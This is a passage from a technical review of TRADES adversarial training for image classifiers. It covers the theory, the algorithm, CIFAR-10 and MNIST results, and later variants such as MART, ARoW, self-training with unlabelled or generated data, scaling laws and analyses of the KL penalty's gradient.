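The left inequality is Theorem 3.1 rearranged. The right one means that the two sides of the bound can be arbitrarily close, so no smaller formula built from the same quantities could hold in every case. The bound is tight in the worst case, but a particular network's robust error on particular images may be far below it.

The worst case in the proof has two input points, both more likely to be positive, and a classifier that gives both a negative score. All of its predictions have the same sign, so its boundary error is zero. The proof then makes λ very small, which multiplies f(x)f(x′) by a huge number and drives P(f) towards zero. All the error in the example is natural error, so it shows that the older calibration result is tight but gives almost no information about how closely P(f) follows the boundary error.

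Zhang and colleagues also measured the gap between the two sides of the bound. They trained a small network with the hinge loss to tell 1s from 3s in MNIST at ε = 0.1, and estimated both sides with a 20-step PGD attack. The sides differed by 0.0059 to 0.0068 for four values of λ, a gap they called very small. However, the robust error was only 0.0057 to 0.0066, so the bound was about twice the robust error. The gap was small because the task was easy, and the experiment does not show how loose the bound would be on CIFAR-10, where robust error is over 40%.

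### From two classes to the training loss

The bound suggests training a two-class network to minimise

φ( f(x) y ) + maximum over permitted x′ of φ( f(x) f(x′) / λ )

Zhang and colleagues dropped ψ⁻¹ to keep the implementation simple and relied on λ to make up for it. For more than two classes, they replaced φ with a multi-class loss L and moved λ outside:

L( p(x), y ) + (1/λ) · maximum over permitted x′ of L( p(x), p(x′) )

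The weight 1/λ is the β of the training loss. They called this extension a heuristic, and neither theorem covers it.

In the TRADES paper, L is cross-entropy, while the usual code computes the penalty as a KL divergence. The two differ only by the entropy of p(x), which does not depend on x′, so the inner attack finds the same x′ with either one. The choice does matter for the weight update, which can change p(x) and so its entropy.

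It also determines how much of the theory still holds. The next table compares three possible penalties for a two-class network, with λ = 1 and base-2 logarithms. The first two columns give the probability of class 1.

| On x | On x′ | Logistic φ( f(x) f(x′) ) | Cross-entropy | KL(clean‖adversarial) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 1.001 | 1.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.971 | 0.993 | 0 |
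| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0002 | 0.286 | 0 |

In the first row, the attack changes the predicted class, so a valid upper bound on boundary error must be at least 1. The logistic loss from the theorem meets this requirement. So does cross-entropy, which is at least 1 whenever the two predicted classes differ, for any number of classes. The KL divergence is only 0.001, and no fixed β can raise it to 1 in every case, because the divergence approaches zero as the two probabilities approach ½ from opposite sides.

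The other two rows show a related difference between the theorem's penalty and the KL divergence. The theorem's penalty falls only when the network is both consistent and confident on the two inputs, which keeps x away from the boundary. The KL divergence, however, is already zero for a network that outputs 0.55 for both inputs.

The label loss makes up for much of this, since it is high when the true class has a probability near ½. With two classes and β = 6, the label loss and the KL penalty add up to at least 0.89 (again in base 2) for every input that an attacker can get misclassified. The average total loss divided by 0.89 is therefore still an upper bound on robust error, though it differs from the bound in Theorem 3.1 and requires the exact maximum over x′. PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the loss computed in training can be too low, and a low TRADES loss does not prove that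 a network is robust.

*THAT* (2021) argues that the bound stops being tight beyond two classes and that the KL penalty becomes "extremely pathological" on problems the size of ImageNet, because the penalty sums over every class and the many classes with tiny probabilities together dominate the sum. However, KL(clean‖adversarial) multiplies each class's term by its clean probability, so classes with tiny clean probabilities can dominate only if they hold a fair amount of probability together or if the attack reduces their probabilities by enormous factors. For large datasets, *THAT* proposes replacing the KL penalty with one based on the inner products of the network's internal features, in which large entries count most.

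### Argument order and gradient flow in the code

The call in the code looks reversed. *Friendly Adversarial Training* (Jingfeng Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020), a variant that uses gentler attacks, includes a TRADES loss adapted from the official repository. It passes the log-probabilities for x′ as the first argument of a library function and the probabilities for x as the second. The function, PyTorch's *KLDivLoss*, treats the second argument as the target and computes

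target · log( target / input )

The result is therefore KL(clean‖adversarial), and *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) gives the same order for TRADES. In the three-class example from the start, this divergence is 0.229, not 0.319. The theory does not determine the order, since Zhang and colleagues allowed the two predictions to be swapped in their multi-class formula.

Neither prediction has a stop-gradient in this code, so a weight update can lower the penalty by moving p(x′) towards p(x), p(x) towards p(x′), or both. In virtual adversarial training, an update could lower the penalty only by moving p(x′) towards p(x).

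### The algorithm

For each batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, TRADES does the following:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.001 to every pixel of x to make a starting point for x′.
2. Compute the gradient of the divergence between p(x) and p(x′) with respect to the pixels of x′.
3. Move every pixel by 0.007 in the direction of the gradient's sign, then bring any pixel that has moved more than 0.031 from its original value back to that limit.
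4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until x′ has taken ten steps.
5. Compute the label loss on x and β times the divergence between p(x) and p(x′), and update the weights to lower their sum.

The noise in the first step has the same purpose as the random direction in virtual adversarial training. The gradient of the divergence is zero at x′ = x, so without the noise the attack would never leave the clean image.

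The starting noise has a standard deviation of 0.001, about a quarter of one level on the 0–255 scale. This is far smaller than the random start in Mądry's method, which can lie anywhere in the permitted region. Such a small start is enough because the attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so the first step moves the pixels by the full 0.007 however small the gradient is. Close to x, the gradient is approximately Hr, where r is the noise and H is the matrix of second derivatives from virtual adversarial training. The first step of TRADES therefore computes the same product as one round of power iteration, but keeps only the signs instead of rescaling the vector to length 1. Ten steps of 0.007 add up to 0.07, enough for a pixel to cross the whole permitted range of 0.062.

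The clean prediction p(x) is constant during the search for x′. *Torchattacks*, a library of attack algorithms (Kim, 2020), lists this search as a separate attack, and its code computes p(x) once and blocks the gradient through it. One training step with ten attack steps needs about twelve forward and backward passes, ten for the attack and one each for x and x′ in the weight update.

In the three-class example, the network predicts (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) on x and (0.60, 0.35, 0.05) on x′, and class 1 is correct. With β = 6, the loss is

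−log 0.90 + 6 × 0.2285 = 0.105 + 1.371 ≈ 1.48

The penalty accounts for 93% of the total, although the network classifies both images correctly. If an update changed both predictions to (0.75, 0.20, 0.05), the label loss would rise to 0.288, but the penalty would drop to zero and the total would fall from 1.48 to 0.29. TRADES therefore strongly favours consistent predictions, even when they are somewhat less confident on clean images. Replacing the KL divergence with cross-entropy would give a loss of about 3.73 for the same starting predictions. The additional 2.25 is six times the entropy of the clean prediction, and training could reduce it by making that prediction more confident.

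*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* found that the label loss on clean images dominates the TRADES loss in the first epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training images). An untrained network gives almost the same prediction for a clean image x and its adversarial version x′, so the KL term has little divergence to penalise until the network has learned to tell the classes apart.

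### Accuracy at different values of β

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β and attacked them with 20-step PGD at ε = 0.031. The last column of the table is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, which is the boundary error that this attack found.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.78% |
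| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 46.41% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.33% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 37.00% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 34.15% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 32.65% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.08% |

Raising β from 1 to 2 increased robust accuracy by 3.5 points and reduced clean accuracy by 1.8. Raising it from 4 to 5 reduced clean accuracy by 1.2 points and increased robust accuracy by only 0.4, about as much as the reported uncertainty of 0.3. Boundary error kept falling as β rose, but by the end most of the reduction came from images that the network now misclassified without an attack. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the trade-off almost disappeared. Robust accuracy rose from 91.09% to 95.65% between β = 0.1 and β = 5, while clean accuracy fell from 99.41% to 99.16%. Zhang and colleagues suggested that this was because MNIST is an easier task.

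For their main comparison they used a WideResNet-34-10 and the same 20-step attack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

With β = 1, TRADES had lower natural error and lower boundary error than Mądry's method. With β = 6, its natural error was 2.4 points higher than with Mądry's method, but boundary error fell from 40.3% to 28.3%. Extending the attack from 20 steps to 1,000 lowered robust accuracy only from 56.61% to 56.43%, whereas a far shorter extension had broken the released logit pairing model.

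They also tested transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes altered images on one network and uses them against another. Mądry's network had 66.00% accuracy on images computed on the β = 1 TRADES network, while the TRADES network had 70.14% accuracy on images computed on Mądry's. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the two methods were nearly equal under a 40-step attack, with 96.07% accuracy for TRADES and 96.01% for Mądry's.

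The nine-point lead on CIFAR-10 reflects early stopping as well as the loss, and early stopping probably accounts for a good part of it. The official TRADES code stops training one epoch after a cut in the learning rate, before robust overfitting has much effect. According to the *robust overfitting* repository, which accompanies Rice, Wong and Kolter's paper, training TRADES to convergence significantly raises its robust test error, and early-stopped PGD training performs as well as TRADES or slightly better.

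### The 2018 competition

The NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge tested TRADES against attacks that its designers had not chosen. Defenders submitted classifiers for Tiny ImageNet, and attackers could see only the predicted class, with no probabilities or gradients. The organisers ran the five best entries from the untargeted attack track against each defence and scored it by the average Euclidean size of the smallest change to an image that made it fail, so a higher score was better.

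Zhang and colleagues entered ResNet models trained with their method and came first among 1,995 submissions, with a mean distance 11.41% greater than the runner-up's. An attack that used a TRADES network to generate its images also won the targeted attack track.

A winning entry depends on many decisions besides the training loss, so the margin cannot be credited to the KL penalty alone. The result does suggest that the penalty remains usable with 200 classes, which is some evidence against the concern in *THAT*, though ImageNet has five times as many classes.

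### Later attacks on the released models

Zhang and colleagues published the weights of their β = 6 CIFAR-10 network and invited other researchers to attack it. Every result in their public table is for this same model, which has 84.92% clean accuracy, so any difference between results comes from the attack.

| Attack | Date of entry | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | original | 61.06% |
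| PGD, 20 steps | original | 56.61% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | original | 56.43% |
| FAB | June 2019 | 53.44% |
| MultiTargeted | October 2019 | 53.07% |
| AutoAttack | undated | 53.08% |
| ODI-PGD | February 2020 | 53.01% |
| EWR-PGD | December 2020 | 52.92% |

Running PGD for fifty times as many steps lowered TRADES's robust accuracy by 0.18 points, while FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, lowered it by another three points. The full AutoAttack brought it to 53.08% and the strongest attack entry to 52.92%, a difference of 16 images in a test set of 10,000. The original evaluation had overstated robustness by 3.7 points, but later results varied little, with six entries between 52.92% and 53.08%. The accuracy of Mądry's network fell by a similar amount under AutoAttack, to 44.04%, so TRADES still led by nine points.

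Attacks with the same name can differ greatly in strength. The original TRADES paper listed 81.24% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, only 3.7 points below clean accuracy. *Friendly Adversarial Training* lists 54.47% for the β = 6 network under an attack of the same name, which in its code takes 30 PGD steps on the Carlini–Wagner loss. Its documentation also notes a smaller discrepancy in the TRADES evaluation, where the attack starts at the clean image in the paper but at a random point in the official code.

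The MNIST model lost about as much. Its robust accuracy was 96.07% under 40-step PGD and 95.60% under 1,000 steps, but Square Attack reduced it to 92.58% in March 2020, and the strongest entry, from August 2021, reduced it to 92.46%. Square Attack uses no gradients, so it should not beat a 1,000-step gradient attack by three points if the model's gradients are a reliable guide for the attack. The MNIST model therefore probably masks its gradients to some extent.

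## Weighting the penalty and adding unlabelled and generated data, from 2019

TRADES applies its consistency penalty with the same weight β to every image and computes it only on labelled images, although the KL divergence between p(x) and p(x′) does not use the label. Later researchers kept the penalty but changed one of these two choices. Weighting some images more than others has raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by about one percentage point at best. Adding unlabelled photographs, and later millions of synthetic images, has raised it far more.

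### Misclassified images and the MART loss

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) first tested which training images matter most for robustness. They trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with Mądry's method, after which it still misclassified 13% of the clean training images. They then retrained it several times, changing how they treated either those images or an equal number of correctly classified ones. Robust accuracy fell drastically when they left the misclassified images unattacked, but only slightly when they left the others unattacked. Adding a KL penalty to either group improved robustness, and the gain was larger when the penalty covered the misclassified images.

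Their method, misclassification aware adversarial training (MART), therefore concentrates the penalty on images that the network gets wrong:

loss = BCE( p(x′), y ) + β · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ) · ( 1 − p(y|x) )

BCE is a "boosted" cross-entropy with two terms:

BCE( p(x′), y ) = −log p(y|x′) − log( 1 − maximum over k ≠ y of p(k|x′) )

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy on the adversarial image. The second grows with the probability of the most likely wrong class. MART's inner attack uses PGD to maximise the ordinary cross-entropy. This makes MART closer to Mądry's method with an added penalty than to TRADES, whose attack maximises the KL divergence and whose label loss is computed on the clean image x.

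The factor 1 − p(y|x) comes from counting errors. If the network classifies x correctly, an attack that changes the prediction also makes it wrong, so a separate consistency term would count the same error twice. If the network misclassifies x, a changed prediction and a wrong prediction are different events, so the consistency term is not redundant. Strictly, the penalty should apply only to misclassified images, but gradient descent cannot optimise an on/off rule, so Wang and colleagues used a factor that rises smoothly as the predicted probability of the true class falls.

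The table compares two images with β = 5, the value in their main experiments. Class 1 is correct for both.

| | Confident and correct | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction on x | (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) | (0.35, 0.60, 0.05) |
| Prediction on x′ | (0.60, 0.35, 0.05) | (0.08, 0.90, 0.02) |
| Boosted cross-entropy | 0.511 + 0.431 = 0.942 | 2.526 + 2.303 = 4.828 |
| KL(clean‖adversarial) | 0.229 | 0.319 |
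| 1 − p(y\|x) | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Weighted penalty | 0.114 | 1.037 |
| Total loss | 1.06 | 5.87 |

The KL divergence is 1.4 times as large for the misclassified image as for the confident one, but the weighted penalty is nine times as large. With the same β, TRADES would have a penalty of 1.14 for the confident image, ten times MART's.

In tests with a ResNet-18, removing the KL term, the factor or both significantly reduced robustness. The KL term mainly limited robust overfitting late in training. With a WideResNet-34-10, MART's accuracy under 20-step PGD was 58.56% at its best checkpoint and 57.39% at its last, compared with 56.40% and 53.16% for TRADES.

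### Weighting by vulnerability, and the AutoAttack results

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, Yang, Kong and Kim based the weight on the attacked image instead. Their method, ARoW, keeps the label loss on x, as TRADES does, and multiplies the KL divergence by 2(1 − p(y|x′)). The two weightings differ most when the network classifies the clean image confidently but an attacker can easily change the prediction. If the true class has a probability of 0.90 on x and 0.05 on x′, MART's factor is 0.10 and ARoW's is 1.90.

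ARoW's factor comes from a bound on robust error that holds for any number of classes. An attack can make a correct prediction wrong only if it changes the predicted class and leaves the true class with a probability of ½ or less. Robust error is therefore at most the natural error plus the probability that both conditions hold. The factor 2(1 − p(y|x′)) is at least 1 whenever the second condition holds. The KL divergence replaces the first condition, so the training loss, as in TRADES, is not an upper bound on robust error, which Yang and colleagues acknowledged.

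They trained WideResNet-34-10 networks with several methods and averaged each network's weights over training to limit robust overfitting. GAIR-AT, in the table, has no KL penalty. Its label loss gives more weight to images that PGD can make the network misclassify in fewer steps.

| Method | Clean, CIFAR-10 | PGD-20, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
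| Mądry's method | 87.02% | 57.50% | 53.98% | 28.66% |
| GAIR-AT | 85.44% | 67.27% | 46.41% | 24.19% |
| TRADES | 85.86% | 56.79% | 54.31% | 29.07% |
| MART | 83.17% | 57.84% | 51.84% | 29.68% |
| ARoW | 87.65% | 58.38% | 55.15% | 30.42% |

On CIFAR-10, MART beats TRADES by one point under PGD but trails it by 2.5 points under AutoAttack. GAIR-AT drops from first place under PGD to last under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, MART does slightly better than TRADES under AutoAttack, so its weighting is not always harmful.

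MART's CIFAR-10 network had 56.30% accuracy under AutoAttack's gradient-based attack on the cross-entropy loss, but 51.87% when the attack used the gradient of a loss based on ratios of logit differences. Yang and colleagues attributed this gap to gradient masking. Wang and colleagues had checked for masking with the gradient-free SPSA attack and found that it did no better than PGD. Square Attack, which is also gradient-free, left 58.59% accuracy, so it would not have exposed the problem either.

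Part of ARoW's lead over TRADES comes from label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the true class to the others. TRADES with the same smoothing reached 54.66% under AutoAttack, so the weighting accounts for about half a point of robust accuracy and 1.3 points of clean accuracy. The gains were largest in the least robust group of test images, where the number that withstood a ten-step PGD attack rose from 317 with TRADES to 357 with ARoW. In the most robust group, it rose only from 3,524 to 3,529. Clean accuracy on the worst class rose from 67.1% to 74.5%.

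### Self-training with unlabelled photographs

Reweighting does not address the small size of the training set. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network resisted attack on nearly 100% of its training images but only 46% of test images. In 2019, two groups independently proposed closing this gap with unlabelled images.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, called their method robust self-training:

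1. Train an ordinary, non-robust classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use its predictions as labels for the unlabelled images. These are called pseudo-labels.
3. Train a new network on both sets with the TRADES loss.

The pseudo-label is used only in the label loss, and the KL penalty is unchanged. An ordinary classifier is a good source of pseudo-labels because it is more accurate on clean images than a robust one.

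Carmon and colleagues also proved that the extra examples needed for robustness can be unlabelled in a simple model where each class is a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions. If n₀ labelled examples are enough to learn a reasonably accurate classifier, a robust one takes about ε²√(d/n₀) times as many. Wrong pseudo-labels weaken the average signal without reversing it, and averaging over enough examples removes the noise. In their proofs, self-training uses 72 times as many unlabelled examples as supervised training uses labelled ones, but this factor does not grow with d.

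For CIFAR-10, they took 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 was drawn from. They trained a classifier to recognise the ten classes and an eleventh "none of these" class, used its scores to choose 50,000 images per class, and excluded any that closely resembled a test image. A WideResNet-28-10 trained with these added images had 89.7% clean accuracy and 62.5% under the strongest PGD attack they tried, compared with 84.9% and 55.4% for the released TRADES model. About half the gain came from the first 100,000 images.

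Adding images improved robust accuracy much more than labelling them correctly did. On SVHN, with ε = 4/255, adding 531,000 pseudo-labelled images to the 73,000 labelled ones raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0%. Using the true labels for the added images raised it only to 86.4%.

The KL penalty needs no label, so it might work on unlabelled images without pseudo-labels. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) compared the options on the same 500,000 images in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*. The table reports robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack.

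| Training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no added images | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| TRADES, no added images | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Consistency penalty alone on added images | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Pseudo-labels with Mądry's loss | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Pseudo-labels with the TRADES loss | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The penalty alone gained only 1.1 points over TRADES, compared with 7.7 when the added images also had pseudo-labels. A likely reason is that even an imperfect pseudo-label discourages consistent but wrong predictions, which the penalty alone allows. In the last two rows, which use the same data, TRADES gained 4.6 points of robust accuracy over Mądry's loss and lost 2.1 points of clean accuracy.

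Raghunathan and colleagues used linear regression to explain how adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy even when every added example has the correct target. Suppose the true weights on two features are (1, 0), the original data carry no information about either weight, and training chooses the smallest weights that fit the data. Ordinary training gives (0, 0). Adding an example with both features equal to 1 and the correct target of 1 changes the weights to (0.5, 0.5). If the features have variances of 1 and 9, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 2.5.

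Unlabelled inputs reveal those variances. Among all weights that fit the new example, (0.9, 0.1) gives predictions closest on average to the ordinary model's, and its error is only 0.1. Pseudo-labels have a similar effect, because they pull the robust model's clean predictions towards the ordinary model's. For linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that robust self-training never has a higher clean error than the ordinary model. However, the robust neural networks in the table all had clean accuracy at least 3.4 points below ordinary training.

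### Unsupervised adversarial training

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) tested two losses for unlabelled images in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* One is KL(clean‖adversarial) with a stop-gradient on the clean prediction, as in virtual adversarial training but with a multi-step attack. The other is the cross-entropy between a pseudo-label and the adversarial prediction. Their best method, UAT++, uses both.

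With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, supervised training reached 32.5% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack. Adding 32,000 unlabelled images with UAT++ raised this to 54.1%, close to the 55.5% reached with true labels for all the images. The KL loss without pseudo-labels also helped, by 12.9 points, so it is more useful when labels are scarce than it was in Raghunathan's comparison. Training on pseudo-labels beat the purely supervised methods by 6.3 points even when the classifier that supplied them was wrong 48% of the time.

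When Uesato and colleagues added images to the full CIFAR-10 training set, the results depended on which images they added. They also drew on 80 Million Tiny Images, but selected images by search term and by the confidence of a ten-class classifier. The table gives robust accuracy under MultiTargeted, a stronger attack.

| Network | Added images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.92% | 52.58% |
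| UAT++, WideResNet-34-8 | 100,000 | 86.04% | 52.64% |
| UAT++, WideResNet-34-8 | 200,000 | 85.85% | 53.35% |
| UAT++, WideResNet-34-8 | 500,000 | 78.34% | 48.99% |
| UAT++, WideResNet-106-8 | 200,000 | 86.46% | 56.30% |

They attributed the drop at 500,000 images to images that did not belong to any CIFAR-10 class. Carmon and colleagues benefited from the same number of images, perhaps because their filter had a "none of these" class. At 200,000 images, the 34-layer network still had low robust accuracy on its training data. This suggested that the network was too small, and tripling its depth added three points.

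### Images from diffusion models

Generative models can supply as many extra images as a researcher has the computing power to produce. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) added one million images from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image over many small steps. The model was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, so the method used no outside images. The generated images raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 by 6.29 points, and training on them alone worked better than training on the 50,000 real images alone. Images from other kinds of generative model helped much less.

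*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) pseudo-labelled generated images with a non-robust classifier, as in robust self-training. Its best model reached 66.10% robust accuracy under AutoAttack combined with MultiTargeted. This was 8.96 points above the previous best result without outside data and slightly above the best result with outside data (65.87%).

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used a newer diffusion model to generate up to 50 million images, and trained with TRADES at β = 5. When the synthetic set exceeded one million images, real images made up 20% of each batch. A WideResNet-70-16 trained this way reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack.

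Weighting the penalty still improves robust accuracy when training includes millions of synthetic images. In *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023), a WideResNet-28-10 trained with 20 million synthetic images had 63.03% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with plain TRADES and 64.31% with a weighted version, but the weighted version's clean accuracy was 0.6 points lower.

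### Scaling laws and the current leader

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness depends on model size, the number of images and their quality. They used the TRADES loss with β = 5 throughout, and trained WideResNets of 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. They measured quality by the Fréchet Inception distance, which is lower when synthetic images are statistically closer to real ones. One of their formulas for the test loss is

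L = A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of images, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. B and E depend on image quality, while A and the exponents a and b are fitted constants. The formula implies that, with good images, model size and dataset size should grow at about the same rate as each other when the compute budget increases.

By this measure, the best earlier network was too large for its dataset. A WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million weights, trained with the same compute, reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the earlier network, which has 267 million. A WideResNet-94-16 trained with more compute leads RobustBench for CIFAR-10.

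All the networks in the next table used the TRADES loss. Yang and colleagues measured the second figure.

| Source | Network | Added images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 53.08% |
| Carmon and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | 500,000 photographs | 59.58% |
| *Better Diffusion Models* | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 73.71% |

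The loss barely changed, so almost all of the 20.6-point rise must come from other sources. Adding one million synthetic images gained over six points without a larger network, and larger networks then made use of still more images. The runs also differ in training length, weight averaging and other settings, so the table doesn't show exactly how much each change contributed. Redesigning the network has had a smaller effect. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports 61.10% for its new architecture, one point above the best earlier result in its comparison.

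The second-placed CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench adds an operation to Bartoldson's leading network after training, to suppress small variations in its internal features. The third is another of Bartoldson's TRADES networks. *Better Diffusion Models* leads for CIFAR-100, also with TRADES. These positions show what the loss can achieve with enough data and compute, but not that it beats every alternative at this scale. They may also reflect a lack of recent entries, as the 98 CIFAR-10 models Bunzel took from the ranking in 2026 all date from 2018 to 2024.

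Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90% however much data and compute researchers used. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, whereas their best model took a little over 10²¹. To investigate the limit, three members of the team classified the 2,629 test images that this model had misclassified under AutoAttack. Average human accuracy on the full test set was 90.46%, assuming that people would classify all the other images correctly.

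The team judged 727 of the altered images invalid, because they no longer clearly showed the labelled class or seemed to show a different one. Without these images, the model's robust accuracy would be 79.49%. Three researchers are a small sample, but the result suggests that an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 sometimes lets an attacker change what a 32-by-32 picture shows. Preliminary tests indicated that attacks during training can also produce invalid images. When they do, the consistency penalty trains the network to give the same prediction for the clean and altered images, even though a person would classify them differently.

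## How the KL term's gradient works, and what has been proposed in its place

Several groups have tried to improve or replace the KL(clean‖adversarial) penalty in TRADES, but they disagree about what is wrong with it. The simplest way to compare their criticisms is to work out how the penalty changes the weights in a single update.

### The gradient on each side

Let z be the logits for the clean image x and z′ the logits for x′, with softmax probabilities p and q. Since log qᵢ = z′ᵢ − log Σ exp(z′ⱼ), the part of KL(p‖q) that depends on z′ is

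−Σ pᵢ z′ᵢ + log Σ exp(z′ⱼ)

The first term has the derivative −pᵢ and the second has the derivative qᵢ, so

∂KL/∂z′ᵢ = qᵢ − pᵢ

The clean side takes one more step, because p appears both as the weight and inside the logarithm. Changing pₖ changes the divergence at the rate log(pₖ/qₖ) + 1. Raising zᵢ changes pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and every other pₖ at the rate −pᵢpₖ. Multiplying these rates and adding over the classes gives

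∂KL/∂zᵢ = pᵢ [ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) − KL(p‖q) ]

KL(p‖q) is the average log-ratio under p, so the bracket is the difference between class i's log-ratio and that average. The table shows the values of both formulas for the three-class example, where p = (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), q = (0.60, 0.35, 0.05) and class 1 is correct. The last column is the gradient of the label loss on x, which is p minus the label.

| Class | KL, adversarial logit | KL, clean logit | Label loss, clean logit |
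|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.300 | 0.159 | −0.100 |
| 2 | 0.270 | −0.136 | 0.080 |
| 3 | 0.030 | −0.023 | 0.020 |

Gradient descent moves each logit against the sign of its gradient. The penalty therefore raises the score of the true class on x′ and lowers it on x. The label loss opposes the second effect, but with β = 6 the penalty's pull on that clean logit is 0.96 and the label loss's is only 0.10. The two balance at a β of about 0.63. At any higher weight, TRADES makes the network less confident about this correctly classified clean image. (The logits do not move independently in practice, since both images pass through the same weights.)

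With two classes, the gradient on the clean logit of class 1 simplifies to p(1 − p) times the difference between the clean and adversarial log-odds, where the log-odds are log[p/(1 − p)]. The next table gives the size of each gradient when class 1 is correct.

| Probability on x | Probability on x′ | Pull on adversarial logit | Pull on clean logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
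| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The KL term barely changes a confident clean prediction, even if the attack completely overturns it. When the clean prediction is uncertain, the term pushes it harder than it pushes the adversarial prediction. Images with uncertain clean predictions lie close to the decision boundary, so this is one way a large β can reduce clean accuracy.

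A stop-gradient on the clean prediction sets the gradient for the clean logits to zero and leaves q − p for the adversarial logits. The penalty then trains the network exactly as cross-entropy would with the clean prediction as soft labels. When p and q are already close, the two gradients are nearly equal and opposite, so removing one roughly halves the speed at which the logits approach each other. Reversing the arguments of the divergence swaps the two gradient formulas.

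The stop-gradient that helped in virtual adversarial training may not help in TRADES, because Miyato and colleagues used a much weaker attack and most of their images had no labels.

### The decoupled KL loss

*Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2023) rewrites the penalty as a sum of two familiar losses, one for each side. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, develop the idea further. Write Δⱼₖ = zⱼ − zₖ for the gap between two clean logits and Δ′ⱼₖ for the same gap on x′. The decoupled loss is

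¼ Σⱼₖ pⱼpₖ ( Δⱼₖ − Δ′ⱼₖ )² − Σⱼ pⱼ log qⱼ

with stop-gradients on the weights pⱼpₖ, on Δ′ in the first term and on p in the second. The first term is a weighted squared error that moves only the clean logits. The second is a soft-label cross-entropy that moves only the adversarial ones. Differentiating them gives the two formulas above.

The decoupled loss and the KL divergence have the same gradients but can differ in value. In the three-class example, the decoupled loss is about 0.75 and the KL divergence 0.23, but an optimiser minimising either would take the same step.

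The squared error resembles adversarial logit pairing, but it compares the logit gaps between classes, so adding a constant to every logit has no effect. It also weights each pair of classes by the clean probabilities. In the example, the pair (1, 2) has a weight of 0.072 and accounts for 85% of the gradient on the clean logit of class 1. The pair (2, 3) has a weight of 0.0016, so the gap between the two wrong classes has little effect on the penalty.

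Cui and colleagues see two faults in this structure. One is that the squared error contributes no gradient when the first prediction is frozen, as it always is in distillation, where p comes from a fixed teacher. They remove the stop-gradient from Δ′ so that the squared error also sends gradient to the adversarial logits, or to the student's logits in distillation.

The other fault is that the weights depend on a single prediction, which may be wrong. Suppose class 1 is correct but the network predicts (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) for x. The pair (2, 3), which contains only wrong classes, then has the same weight as (1, 2), and (1, 3) has almost none. Cui and colleagues replace p in the weights with the network's average prediction over all training images of the true class. If that average were (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), the weights would be 0.14 for (1, 2), 0.07 for (1, 3) and 0.02 for (2, 3). The 2025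 version also raises the weights to a power between 0 and 1, which makes them more even.

The table shows the effect of each change. The first two columns of results are for adversarial training on CIFAR-100, starting from a strengthened TRADES that also perturbs the weights and increases ε during training. The last column gives only clean accuracy, for ordinary distillation from a ResNet-34 to a ResNet-18 on ImageNet.

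| Loss | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | ImageNet, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
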